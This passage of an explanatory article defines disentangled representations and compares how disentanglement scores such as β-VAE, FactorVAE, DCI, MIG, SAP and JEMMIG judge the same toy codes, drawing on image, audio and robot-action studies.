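# Measuring disentanglement in learned representations, and why image and audio results are hard to compare

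## What a disentangled representation is

In machine learning, a representation is the list of numbers into which a model turns its input. In a disentangled representation, different parts of that list depend on different causes of variation in the data. For example, if each picture in a set shows one object and the objects vary in colour and shape, some numbers depend on the colour and others on the shape, so repainting an object changes only the colour numbers. For recordings of different speakers reading different words, one group of numbers depends on who is speaking and another on what they say. Ordinary training doesn't force this separation, and in an entangled representation most numbers depend on several causes at once.

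*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea of disentangled representations back at least to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1992. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022), a review of disentanglement scores, lists better predictions on later tasks, less need for training data, easier interpretation and improved fairness among the benefits.

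### Codes and the models that make them

Much of the research uses an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, the code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the input from the code alone. Each number in the code is a latent dimension. In *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, Eastwood and Williams (2018) compressed colour pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers, into codes of ten numbers. Jeffares and Liu (2025), in *An Introduction to Discrete Variational Autoencoders*, describe the process as lossy compression that tries to keep the most essential information.

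A plain autoencoder leaves its codes without any structure, so decoding a randomly chosen code usually produces nonsense, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. Kingma and Welling introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE) in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), which fixes this problem. For each input, the VAE's encoder outputs a probability distribution, usually described by a mean and a variance for each dimension, and the decoder reconstructs the input from a random sample of that distribution. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises distributions far from a fixed, simple one, normally a standard bell curve with independent dimensions.

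That penalty pushes the dimensions towards independence, which is why the VAE became a usual starting point for disentanglement. A popular variant, the β-VAE, multiplies the penalty by a number β greater than 1. Kim and Mnih (2018) explain in *Disentangling by Factorising* that this makes the dimensions more independent, but the code holds less information about the input and reconstructions get worse.

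### Factors of variation

A factor of variation is a property that differs between data items and helps produce them. Examples are colour and shape in pictures, and speaker and words in recordings.

Whether a representation is disentangled depends on which factors someone chooses to separate. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) illustrates this with a set of rectangles. Length and width describe every rectangle completely, and so do width and diagonal, but a code that separates length from width does not separate width from diagonal. Higgins and colleagues therefore define disentanglement only relative to a chosen division into factors. In their example, an object moves about a grid and changes colour. Suppose a code has one block of numbers for colour and another for position, and the position block mixes horizontal and vertical movement. The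 code is disentangled if position counts as one factor, but entangled if horizontal and vertical position count as two.

Under this definition, some factors cannot be separated by any model. Turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then 90 degrees about another gives a different result from making the same turns in the opposite order, so rotations about the three axes have to share one block.

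In real data, distinct factors can also depend on each other. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of fruit pictures, where colour depends on the type of fruit, so any number that encodes the type also carries some information about the colour. Recordings have the same problem whenever each speaker reads a different text.

### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss*, name three properties that a good code might have. To illustrate them, suppose every picture shows a red circle, a red square, a blue circle or a blue square.

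A code is modular when each dimension carries information about at most one factor. For example, a code of two numbers is modular if one gives the colour (−1 for red, 1 for blue) and the other gives the shape (−1 for a circle, 1 for a square). Replacing these numbers with their sum and difference loses no information, because simple arithmetic recovers the colour and shape, but each number now depends on both factors, so the code is no longer modular. In speech, a code with a dimension that follows the pitch of the voice is also not modular, since pitch depends on the speaker and on whether the sentence is a question.

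A code is compact when each factor occupies only one dimension or a few. The colour-and-shape pair is compact. Sepliarskaia and colleagues give a code for rectangles that is modular but less compact than it could be. It stores the length, the square of the length, the width and the cube of the width, so no dimension mixes the two factors, but each factor takes up two dimensions. A code can also be compact but not modular. For example, a single number could represent the four pictures, with 1 for the red circle, 2 for the red square, 3 for the blue circle and 4 for the blue square. Each factor then occupies one dimension, the fewest possible, but it is the same dimension for both.

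A code is explicit when a simple rule recovers the value of a factor from it. The numbering from 1 to 4 is explicit for colour, because everything below 2.5 is red. It is not explicit for shape, because circles are 1 and 3, squares are 2 and 4, and no single cut-off separates them. The numbers still determine the shape, but recovering it takes a more complicated rule. Explicitness also fails when information is missing or blurred, for instance when noise makes the codes for circles and squares overlap. Ridgeway and Mozer note that how much computation counts as "simple" depends on what the next stage of processing can do.

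Modularity and explicitness are clearly desirable, but compactness is more doubtful. Suppose the pictures also differ in the direction the object faces, and one dimension stores this direction in degrees from 0 to 360. Objects at 1 degree and 359 degrees look almost identical, but their codes lie at opposite ends of the range. If two dimensions store the sine and cosine of the angle instead, the two codes lie close together, so the less compact code is better. Trained models also tend towards such codes. When Eastwood and Williams trained models on pictures of a teapot, several dimensions came to resemble functions such as the sine and cosine of its viewing angle.

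Ridgeway and Mozer add that forcing a network to find the smallest possible code can leave training stuck in poor solutions, and they leave compactness out of their definition of a disentangled representation. The case against requiring compactness is even stronger for audio. Carbonneau and colleagues name phonetic content, the speech sounds in an utterance, as a factor too complex for one dimension to describe.

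The terminology is inconsistent. Eastwood and Williams, who independently developed nearly the same criteria, use "disentanglement" for modularity, "completeness" for compactness and "informativeness" for something close to explicitness. "Disentanglement" can therefore mean either modularity alone or all three properties together. *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (2021) openly uses it both ways and relies on context to distinguish them. *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* (2019) instead uses the terms informativeness, separability and interpretability.

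The field has no single accepted definition of a disentangled representation, so researchers disagree about more than names. Higgins and colleagues found that earlier work agreed on modularity and on the need to capture all the factors, but split over compactness and over whether a linear rule must be enough to read off the factors. *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) therefore overstates the consensus when it reports common agreement that these representations should be modular, compact and explicit. *Learning Disentangled Representations in the Imaging Domain*, a 2022 tutorial on medical images by Liu, Sanchez and colleagues, lists only modularity and informativeness as the desired properties.

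### Single dimensions and whole parts

Disagreement over compactness is largely about how many dimensions should encode a factor. The strict view is that each factor should have one dimension. Kim and Mnih adopt this view, under which a change in one dimension corresponds to a change in one factor, but call it simplistic in the same paper because it doesn't allow for factors that correlate or form hierarchies. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes that the strict formulation often applies only to toy datasets with predefined factors.

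The looser view gives each factor a block of dimensions of any size. Higgins and colleagues propose a definition of this kind, in which the code must divide into blocks such that changing one factor alters only one block. A block can also represent a group of factors. For example, the speaker block of a speech code may mix age, accent and vocal pitch across all its dimensions. A test of single dimensions would find this block entangled, even though it meets the needs of someone who wants to separate speakers from words.

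In *Integrating Latent Block Models into Variational Autoencoders for Disentangled Representation Learning*, Essalih, Khoufache and colleagues (2026) argue that one dimension per factor is too restrictive for something like colour. They built a VAE that sorts its dimensions into blocks during training and tested it on synthetic pictures of a solid object in a room, with 15 dimensions and at most six blocks. Both dimensions in one block controlled the wall colour, as intended, but another block still mixed the object's colour, its shape and the floor colour. The model ranked first of five on a score that requires only that each dimension inform a single factor, but third on a score that is high only when one dimension holds the factor, so its rank depended on whether a factor could be spread over several dimensions.

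A part need not line up with the dimensions. In the sum-and-difference code above, each number mixes colour and shape, but plotting the two numbers as a point and rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates colour and shape again. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) builds on this fact and distinguishes networks whose functions separate after a rotation from those that need a more general linear transformation. Whether such a code counts as disentangled depends on whether its user is willing to find the transformation first.

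Researchers sometimes learn only after training which part of a representation holds which factor. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) describes two automatic ways to identify the parts. One trains a classifier for each factor and checks which dimensions it relies on. The other swaps some dimensions between two inputs, decodes the result and uses a separate pretrained model to detect which factor changed.

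### From looking to probing

Researchers originally checked a code by eye. They varied one dimension, held the others fixed, decoded each version and looked at the resulting row of pictures, a procedure called a latent traversal. If the object changed from red to blue but stayed a square, the dimension had captured colour. Eastwood and Williams still described visual inspection as the standard method in 2018.

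Traversals can reveal when a model has plainly failed, as Kim and Mnih acknowledge, but they are a poor way to compare models. A fair comparison would require a person to inspect traversals for many reference images, random seeds and points in training, and the verdict would still be subjective. Traversals also show only how the decoder uses each dimension, so they miss any information about shape that the colour dimension contains but the decoder ignores.

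A probe avoids both problems. It is a small classifier or regressor that learns to predict a factor from the code, while the encoder that produced the code stays frozen. Eastwood and Williams rendered 200,000 pictures of a teapot that varied in five factors: two viewing angles and the amounts of red, green and blue. They trained a model on pictures from this set, computed the codes, and trained one probe per factor. Then they checked how large each probe's errors were and which dimensions it used.

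The result depends on how powerful the probe is. Eastwood and Williams tested the same codes with a linear probe and with a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can follow curved relationships. With the linear probe, the average error was 0.37 for the code of a VAE and 0.23 for that of InfoGAN, another type of generative model. With the random forest, the VAE had the lower error, at 0.09 against 0.13. *DCI-ES* (2022) reasonably concludes that measuring informativeness, or how much information a code holds, requires a probe strong enough to extract all of it. It treats explicitness, the related property of how easily the information can be extracted, as something to measure separately.

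Most measurement of disentanglement needs labelled factors, because a probe has to learn from correct answers. The experiments in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), for instance, used probes fitted on 10,000 examples with known factors and tested on 5,000 more. Rendered teapots come with labels, because the graphics program needs the angle and the colour to draw the picture. For photographs and recordings, people usually have to write the labels. Kim and Mnih point out that such labels are costly, may be inconsistent and may omit factors that people find hard to identify. Some scores don't need labels, but Carbonneau and colleagues found very few. Methods that learn without labels are therefore hardest to check on the data where they are most useful.

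### Distillation and leakage

Suppose a speech model has one part of its code for the speaker and another for the words. Distillation is the amount of a factor's information that the model has gathered in the part meant for it, such as how much information about the speaker is in the speaker part. This is a loose use of the term. Papers mostly call this property informativeness or explicitness, and often measure it on the whole code instead of one part. Elsewhere in machine learning, distillation has an unrelated meaning, which is training a small model to imitate a large one.

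Leakage is information about a factor in a part not meant for it, such as information about the speaker in the words part. It is a failure of modularity at the level of parts. Good distillation does not rule out leakage. If a model copied the whole speaker part into the words part, distillation of the speaker would stay perfect and leakage would be total. An absence of leakage does not guarantee good distillation either, since a speaker part that is zero for every recording contains no information about the words or the speaker.

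*Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) uses linear probes to address both questions. Some tests predict a factor from one part alone, which gives evidence about distillation. Others remove a part and measure how much information about the factor disappears. If the speaker part predicts the speaker well but removing it removes little information about the speaker, the same information must also be elsewhere in the code. As a baseline, the paper splits the same dimensions into parts at random 20 times. The model's own parts were more selective for factors than the random ones.

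The model divides its code by frequency band, and some factors of speech did not fit that division. Phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish one word from another, scored only 0.07, and a linear probe could not recover them from any single part of the code or from the whole. A leakage test with the same probe would have found almost no phoneme information in the wrong parts of the code, because the probe could find almost none anywhere.

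## Scores that judge single latent dimensions

Most published disentanglement scores compare each dimension of a code with each factor. Carbonneau and colleagues sort these scores into three families. Intervention-based scores measure which dimensions stop changing when a factor is held fixed. Predictor-based scores use probes trained to predict the factors, and measure how well each probe predicts its factor and which dimensions it relies on. Information-based scores estimate how much a dimension's value reveals about a factor's value.

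Suppose again that every picture shows a red circle, a red square, a blue circle or a blue square, and that all four are equally common. A model turns each picture into three numbers. The first, z1, is −1 for red and 1 for blue. The second, z2, is −1 for a circle and 1 for a square. The third, z3, is a copy of z2. This code is modular, because no dimension mixes colour and shape, and explicit, because anyone can read both factors directly from it. But it isn't fully compact, because shape occupies two dimensions and needs only one.

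### Intervention-based scores

The β-VAE score, which Carbonneau and colleagues call Z-diff, comes from the paper that introduced the β-VAE. The evaluator picks a factor at random, say colour, and draws pairs of pictures that share a colour but vary freely in everything else. For each pair, the evaluator takes the absolute difference between the two codes in every dimension, which is zero for a dimension that depends only on colour. The evaluator averages these differences over many pairs and labels the resulting list with the factor held fixed. After repeating this many times, the evaluator trains a linear classifier to predict the factor from the list. The score is the classifier's accuracy.

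In the example code, fixing colour gives average differences of 0 in z1 and 1 in both z2 and z3, because two random shapes differ half the time and their values are then 2 apart. Fixing shape gives an average difference of 1 in z1 and 0 in both z2 and z3. The classifier separates the two cases without error, so the score is 1, and the redundant copy of shape does not lower it.

The β-VAE score is meant to measure modularity, and it assumes no particular relation between factor and code, linear or otherwise. But a code can also get a perfect score without being modular. For example, the single number from the previous section runs from 1 for the red circle to 4 for the blue square. Two pictures of the same colour differ by 0.5 on average, and two pictures of the same shape differ by 1. The size of the difference is enough to identify the fixed factor, so the score is again 1, even though one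 dimension encodes both factors.

Kim and Mnih also point out that the result depends on the classifier's training settings. The classifier can even reach 100% accuracy when the code captures every factor except one, because it learns that the missing factor is the fixed one when none of its inputs is zero. They designed the FactorVAE score, or Z-min variance, to avoid these problems. The evaluator fixes one factor at some value, draws a batch of images that vary in everything else, and divides each dimension by its standard deviation over the whole dataset, so that a dimension with a small range doesn't always look stable. The evaluator then finds the dimension with the lowest variance in the batch and records a vote pairing it with the fixed factor. After 800 votes, the evaluator assigns each dimension to the factor it was paired with most often. The score is the share of votes that agree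 with this assignment.

This classifier has nothing to tune, and an evaluation takes a few seconds, compared with about 30 minutes for the β-VAE score in Kim and Mnih's setup. The example code scores 1. Fixing colour leaves z1 with zero variance. Fixing shape leaves z2 and z3 tied at zero, but the classifier assigns both to shape, so the tie doesn't affect the score. The number from 1 to 4 now scores only 0.5 because every vote goes to the same dimension, whichever factor the evaluator fixed, and the majority rule is right half the time.

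Chance level is 1 divided by the number of factors, so with two factors it is 0.5. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend rescaling both scores so that chance becomes 0. For example, on 2D Shapes, a set of small pictures with five factors, Kim and Mnih reported an average of about 0.82 for the best setting of their own model and 0.73 for the best β-VAE. Chance there is 0.2, so the rescaled values are about 0.78 and 0.66.

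To compute the FactorVAE score, the evaluator must be able to produce data with one factor fixed and all the others varying. Kim and Mnih acknowledge that this fails when the data lack some combinations of factors, and that the score is unsuitable when factors depend on each other. A variant called Z-max variance is more demanding because it fixes every factor except one and looks for the dimension that varies most. With eight factors of ten bins each, the samples in a batch must match on seven factors, which have ten million possible combinations, and Carbonneau and colleagues could not estimate the score reliably from 100,000 samples.

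The interventional robustness score (IRS) measures how far a dimension moves when it should stay still. The evaluator takes the dimensions that belong to a target factor, such as z1 for colour, and averages their values over pictures of one colour. The evaluator then varies the other factors, called nuisance factors, while keeping the colour the same, and measures how far the average moves. After many repetitions, only the largest movement for each colour counts, so one disruptive combination of nuisance factors is enough to lower the score. The final score averages these largest movements over all colours, with more weight on common ones, and a smaller average gives a higher score. In the example code, changing the shape never moves z1 and changing the colour never moves z2 or z3, so the score is perfect.

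Carbonneau and colleagues classify the IRS as a score of both modularity and explicitness. The score relies on the assumption that the known factors explain all the variation in the data. If the pictures also vary in unlabelled lighting, a dimension may change for reasons unrelated to the labelled factors. Continuous factors are also a problem because the evaluator has to sort them into bins. Two angles in the same bin still differ a little, so even a perfect code scores slightly below 1.

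### Predictor-based scores

The best-known probe-based method is Eastwood and Williams's framework, usually called DCI after its three scores: disentanglement (modularity), completeness (compactness) and informativeness (close to explicitness).

The evaluator first trains one probe per factor on the whole code. From each probe the evaluator reads off how much it relies on every dimension. With a lasso, a linear regression that penalises large weights, the importance of a dimension is the size of its weight. A random forest has its own standard measure of importance. The results form a matrix R with a row for each dimension and a column for each factor. For the example code, a random forest that divides its reliance evenly between the two copies of shape gives this matrix:

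| | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| z1 | 1 | 0 |
| z2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| z3 | 0 | 0.5 |

The disentanglement score works along the rows. Dividing a row by its sum turns it into shares p that add up to 1. With K factors, the score of the dimension is

D = 1 + Σ p log_K p

where a share of zero contributes nothing. The sum is the negative of the entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares spread. If one factor has the whole share, the entropy is 0 and D is 1. If all factors have equal shares, the entropy is 1 and D is 0. The overall score is a weighted average in which each dimension counts in proportion to its total importance, so dimensions that carry no information don't matter. All three rows of the example have a single non-zero entry, so disentanglement is 1.

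Completeness uses the same formula on the columns, with a logarithm to base d, the number of dimensions. Colour relies on one dimension and scores 1. Shape relies equally on two, so it scores 1 + 2 × ½ × log₃(½) = 1 − log₃2 ≈ 0.37. The average for the two factors is about 0.68.

Completeness depends on the length of the code because the base of the logarithm is the number of latent dimensions. If the same model had ten dimensions and seven of them were empty, completeness for shape would be 1 − log₁₀2, or about 0.70, although shape would still occupy two dimensions. It therefore measures how concentrated a factor is relative to the number of dimensions available, so scores for codes of different lengths aren't directly comparable.

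Informativeness depends on the probes' prediction errors. Carbonneau and colleagues convert the error into a score between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the error expected from random guessing. Two independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, so the score is 1 minus six times the probe's mean squared error, with negative values set to 0. The example code scores 1.

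The choice of probe affects all three scores, because DCI assumes that the probe can capture the relation between code and factor and that its importances show where the information is. A lasso assumes a linear relation, and its penalty favours dropping redundant inputs such as a second copy of shape. If it ignores z3 completely, completeness for shape becomes 1. When Carbonneau and colleagues simulated eight-dimensional codes, the lasso gave a completeness of 1.0 whether each factor had two copies or four. A random forest gave 0.7 and 0.4, close to the 0.67 and 0.33 that the formula predicts. They consider DCI with a random forest the best all-round choice, although it was by far the slowest score they tested. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* instead used gradient boosted trees, another method that combines many decision trees. Two papers that report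 "DCI" may therefore have measured importance in different ways.

Sepliarskaia and colleagues object to the entropy formula because they think a dimension that reflects one factor well and all the others equally poorly deserves a high score. For example, a dimension with 80% of its importance for one of five factors and 5% for each of the rest scores only about 0.52. The formula heavily penalizes many small dependencies on other factors, and whether it should depends on what the code is for.

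The separated attribute predictability (SAP) score is computed from one latent dimension at a time. For a continuous factor, the evaluator fits a linear regression from each dimension and records R², the share of the factor's variation that the regression explains. The factor's score is the best R² minus the second best, and SAP is the average of these gaps over all factors. The gap is large if one dimension predicts the factor and the others don't, and zero if the two best dimensions predict it equally well or no dimension predicts it. SAP thus combines compactness with explicitness, and you can't tell from a low value which is missing.

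If the evaluator treats colour and shape as numbers, the example code has gaps of 1 for colour and 0 for shape, so SAP is 0.5. SAP assumes a linear relation between a continuous factor and a dimension. For example, the number from 1 to 4 determines the shape completely, but a straight-line fit to it explains only 20% of the variation in shape, compared with 80% for colour.

For categorical factors, SAP replaces the regression with a decision tree and R² with classification accuracy, averaged so that rare and common classes count equally. An uninformative dimension has an R² of 0, but its accuracy on a binary factor is 0.5, because guessing is right half the time. For colour, the best dimension therefore scores 1 and the runner-up 0.5, so the gap is 0.5 instead of 1. This change of measure alone lowers the example code's SAP from 0.5 to 0.25.

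Ridgeway and Mozer's explicitness score measures only how well a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, recognises each value of each factor when trained on the entire code. It ignores which dimensions the classifier uses. The score is the average area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones and is 0.5 for guessing. It assumes discrete factors and, with logistic regression, a roughly linear relation between the code and the factors.

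### Information-based scores

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and a factor with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between a factor and a dimension is the number of bits by which knowing the dimension reduces the uncertainty about the factor. In the example code, z1 has 1 bit of mutual information with colour and 0 bits with shape, while z2 and z3 each have 1 bit with shape and 0 bits with colour.

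For real codes, evaluators usually sort the values of the dimension and the factor into bins and count how often each combination occurs. If P(i, j) is the share of samples in bin i of the factor and bin j of the dimension, the estimate is

I = Σ P(i, j) log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

This method doesn't require a linear or even a steadily rising relation, but the bins must suit the data, and the estimate changes with their number and width.

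To compute the mutual information gap (MIG), the evaluator takes each factor's mutual information with its most informative dimension, subtracts the value for the second most informative dimension, and divides by the factor's entropy. MIG is the average of these gaps over all factors. In the example, colour has a gap of (1 − 0)/1 = 1 and shape has a gap of (1 − 1)/1 = 0, so MIG is 0.5. MIG measures compactness using only the top two dimensions, so a factor with two perfect copies scores 0, the same as a factor with four copies or one that is missing from the code.

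MIG can also miss a lack of modularity. Suppose one latent dimension is a number from 1 to 4 that encodes both colour and shape, and a second dimension is empty. The first carries 1 bit about each factor and the second carries none, so both gaps are 1 and MIG is 1, its maximum.

Two scores address this by starting from the dimension. MIG-sup divides a dimension's information about each factor by that factor's entropy, then subtracts the second-highest result from the highest. The number from 1 to 4 scores 1 − 1 = 0, and the three dimensions of the example code score 1 each. Empty dimensions are a problem because they score 0. If the example code had seven more dimensions, all empty, and the evaluator counted them, MIG-sup would fall from 1 to 0.3. Leaving them out requires a threshold for when a dimension counts as empty, and Carbonneau and colleagues see no objective way to set one.

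The Modularity score, which Ridgeway and Mozer proposed, uses all the factors instead of the top two. For a dimension whose largest mutual information is I*, with K factors, it is

modularity = 1 − (sum of the squared information about all other factors) / ((K − 1) × I*²)

The Modularity score of a code is the average over its dimensions. A dimension that carries equal information about every factor scores 0, and one that carries information about only one factor scores 1. All three dimensions of the example code score 1. Because the formula divides by I*, the score depends only on the relative amounts of information a dimension carries about the factors. A dimension with no information about shape scores the same whether it has 0.01 bits or a full bit about colour, so the Modularity score needs to be paired with a measure of explicitness.

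*Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* introduced JEMMIG, short for joint entropy minus mutual information gap, to cover compactness and modularity in one number. For each factor v, with z* the most informative dimension and z° the runner-up, it is

JEMMIG = H(v, z*) − I(v, z*) + I(v, z°)

Here H(v, z*) is the joint entropy, the total uncertainty about the factor and the dimension. Lower scores are better. For colour in the example code, the joint entropy is 1 bit because z1 and colour always match, so the score is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, the ideal. For shape, the redundant copy raises the score to 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 bit, so the average is 0.5 bits. For the number from 1 to 4, the joint entropy is 2 bits because the dimension still varies once the colour is known, so each factor scores 2 − 1 + 0 = 1 bit. JEMMIG therefore penalises mixing that does not lower the MIG score.

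JEMMIG penalizes a dimension for storing information beyond the labelled factor. If the labels distinguish only red from blue, a dimension that stores the exact shade of red scores worse than one that stores only "red". According to the paper, replacing the joint entropy with the factor's own entropy removes this penalty and gives a score equivalent to the gap. To convert JEMMIG to a scale on which 1 is best, Carbonneau and colleagues divide it by its upper limit, the factor's entropy plus the logarithm of the number of bins, and subtract the result from 1. The same example code then scores 0.75 with two bins and 0.88 with ten.

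The same paper introduced Robust MIG (RMIG), which estimates the same gap using the labels attached to each input. Computing MIG requires knowing which inputs a given factor value can produce, and this is simple only for artificial datasets that list every combination of factor values. Because RMIG uses labels instead, it also works for photographs and continuous factors. The paper also warns that dividing by a factor's entropy enlarges the score of a very unbalanced factor, such as an attribute that only a few photographs have, because its entropy is small.

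WSEPIN, an information-theoretic score from the same paper, needs no labels. It measures how much information about the input each dimension has that no other dimension supplies, then averages these amounts, giving more weight to the more informative dimensions. In the example code, z1 contributes 1 bit of its own, while z2 and z3 duplicate each other and contribute nothing of their own. The weighted average is 1/3 of a bit, and deleting z3 would raise it to 1. But dimensions can be separate without matching any factor a person would name. In the paper's experiments, β-VAEs with β set to 10 had the highest WSEPIN, although the dimensions of another model, FactorVAE, usually matched the labelled factors better. The paper concludes that a proper evaluation should use labelled factors.

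### Why the scores differ on the same code

The table below gives the main scores for three codes of the same four pictures. The first is the running example, the second stores the sum and the difference of the colour and shape values, as in the previous section, and the third stores the number from 1 to 4 in one dimension and leaves the other empty. The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores are rescaled so that chance is 0. SAP uses linear regression and DCI uses a random forest. MIG-sup and Modularity are computed without the empty dimension.

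| Score | Colour once, shape twice | Sum and difference | One number for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE score | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| FactorVAE score | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DCI completeness | 0.68 | 0 | 1 |
| DCI informativeness | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SAP | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| MIG | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| MIG-sup | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Modularity score | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| JEMMIG in bits (0 is best) | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

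The scores disagree mostly because some measure how many factors each dimension encodes and others measure how many dimensions encode each factor. DCI disentanglement, MIG-sup and the Modularity score are of the first kind, so the second copy of shape doesn't lower them. DCI completeness, SAP and MIG are of the second kind, so the copy lowers them. The single number has the opposite effect. It encodes two factors, which lowers the first group of scores, but each factor has exactly one dimension, which fully satisfies MIG and completeness.

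MIG and DCI completeness both measure compactness, but on different scales, and they give the running example 0.5 and 0.68 respectively. For each factor, MIG subtracts the mutual information of the second most informative dimension from that of the most informative one, so a perfect second copy reduces the factor's score to zero. Completeness uses entropy, so a factor spread over two of three dimensions scores higher than one spread over all three. Both scores penalize redundancy, so neither is useful to someone who considers it harmless.

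The sum-and-difference code gets zeros because all these scores judge each dimension separately. Each of its two numbers gives half a bit about colour and half a bit about shape. When the sum is 2 or −2, both factors are certain, but half the time the sum is 0 and reveals nothing about either one alone. Informativeness is still 1, because a probe that sees both numbers can recover both factors. Carbonneau and colleagues regard such a code as fully disentangled but misaligned with its axes, and would like scores that reflect this.

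### The scores in current use

Most of these scores date from 2017 to 2020, and researchers still use them on new kinds of data. *GDLAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied Modularity, MIG and DCI to codes for robot actions. The model learns from videos that have no record of the commands that moved the robot. It compresses the change between two frames into a code that helps predict the later frame. The code has four groups of 32 numbers, and separate groups are meant to hold separate causes of change.

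The team scored the model on 5,000 robot movements it had not trained on, comparing its codes with seven known quantities, six describing the motion of the robot's hand and one its gripper. They estimated mutual information with 20 bins per variable and trained gradient boosted trees for DCI. The model reached 0.86 on Modularity, 0.68 on MIG and 0.88 on DCI, while the best of five earlier models reached 0.58, 0.37 and 0.60. The model trains without labels, but the scores rely on the recorded actions, even though the paper calls them label-free.

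The "DCI" here is only the disentanglement part, so the figure of 0.88 doesn't measure completeness. The Modularity figures come from a modified formula that pools the information within each group and scores the group as one dimension. The earlier models have no groups, so Yang and colleagues treated each of their codes as a single block. A block that describes a whole robot action has to carry information about several of the seven quantities, and this alone lowers its score. Part of the lead on Modularity may therefore come from having four blocks instead of one. The formulas for MIG and DCI use individual dimensions, so the lead on those two is stronger evidence.

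A code can have a Modularity of 0.86 even when some groups hold more than one quantity. If a code captures all seven quantities in four groups, at least one group must hold more than one. Under the formula, a group that is equally informative about two of the seven quantities and uninformative about the other five still scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

### Later designs that keep the properties apart

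Several later proposals keep separate scores for separate properties but replace the parts that evaluators found unreliable. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (Julka, Wang and Granitzer, 2024) introduces the exclusivity disentanglement index (EDI), which has the same three scores as DCI but doesn't get importances from a probe. Instead, it divides the information that one dimension has about a factor by the information that the whole code has about that factor. A small neural network estimates these quantities, so no one has to choose bins. For modularity and compactness, EDI then takes the largest value and subtracts the root mean square of the others, where DCI uses entropy.

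For the running example, EDI gives modularity and explicitness scores of 1. Shape gets a compactness of 1 − √½, or about 0.29, and the average compactness over both factors is about 0.65. This is close to DCI's 0.68 because both formulas use every dimension, not only the top two.

*DCI-ES* keeps the DCI scores and adds one for explicitness. This score can distinguish two codes that both have an informativeness of 1 when a linear model is enough to predict the factors from one code but the other needs a large random forest.

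Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *Enriching Disentanglement*, derive their scores from logical definitions. They define a code as modular if its first part depends only on the first factor and its second part only on the second, where a part may be one dimension or many. To turn this definition into a score, they replace each logical term with a numerical operation. "Equal" becomes a distance, "for all" becomes a maximum or an average, and "there exists" becomes the smallest achievable value. They prove that the resulting modularity score is zero exactly when the code satisfies the definition.

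One of their examples has two binary factors, which can stand for colour and shape. The red circle has the code (1, 2), the red square (3, 4), the blue circle (5, 6) and the blue square (7, 8). The first number should depend only on colour, but it is 1 or 3 for red and 5 or 7 for blue, so its variance is 1 once the colour is fixed. The second should depend only on shape, but it is 2 or 6 for circles and 4 or 8 for squares, so its variance is 4 once the shape is fixed. The two variances add up to 5, whereas they would add up to 0 for a modular code. The computation needs no probe, bins or tuning, and because it is differentiable, a model can also be trained on it directly.

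The running example gets a perfect result if z1 encodes colour and z2 and z3 together encode shape. A code with shape first and colour second does not, because the definition fixes in advance where each factor belongs, whereas MIG and DCI accept any order.

A code that is the same for every picture is perfectly modular under this definition, since no part of it depends on the wrong factor. In Zhang and Sugiyama's simulations, a constant code scored 1.00 on modularity and 0.00 on both MIG and DCI disentanglement. They therefore measure informativeness separately. One of their scores measures whether any two inputs have codes that lie closer together than their factor values do. This can be too strict, because multiplying a factor by 0.01 preserves all the information but still lowers the score by bringing the codes closer together.

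The modularity score compares distances in the code directly, so a model whose code values span a wider range gets a larger variance for the same degree of mixing unless the evaluator rescales the codes first. The score also requires data in which one factor stays fixed while the others vary. Zhang and Sugiyama leave datasets with missing factor combinations or noisy labels to future work.

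## Why the scores disagree and where they fail

When scores disagree on a toy code, anyone can trace why one is 1 and another is 0. Disagreement is harder to judge in a trained model because nobody knows the true relation between factors and dimensions. Carbonneau and colleagues started by asking whether two people who tune the same model with different scores end up with the same settings.

Carbonneau and colleagues trained β-VAEs on two image sets, Cars3D (rendered cars) and SmallNORB (photographs of toys). Six values of β between 0.001 and 100, combined with six code lengths between 2 and 64, gave 36 models per dataset. They ranked the 36 models by each score and compared the rankings with Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. Many pairs of scores agreed only weakly and some gave roughly opposite rankings, even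 when both scores were designed to measure the same property. Pairs that agreed on one dataset mostly agreed on the other, but not to the same degree.

*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* describes two models trained on synthetic pictures of an object in a room. Their latent traversals look about equally good. The first model has the higher MIG (0.66 versus 0.33), but the second has the higher DCI disentanglement (0.94 versus 0.77).

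Most scores that work on existing data, without deliberately fixing factors, first estimate a matrix of how strongly each dimension relates to each factor, then summarise the matrix in one number. The same paper varied these steps separately. MIG, SAP and DCI completeness ranked models very similarly when they summarised the same matrix, which makes sense because all three measure compactness. When the summary stayed the same but the matrix came from boosted trees, mutual information or a support vector machine (a simple classifier), the rankings generally changed. So two papers can disagree because they measure different properties or because they estimate the same property differently.

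### Codes with a known structure

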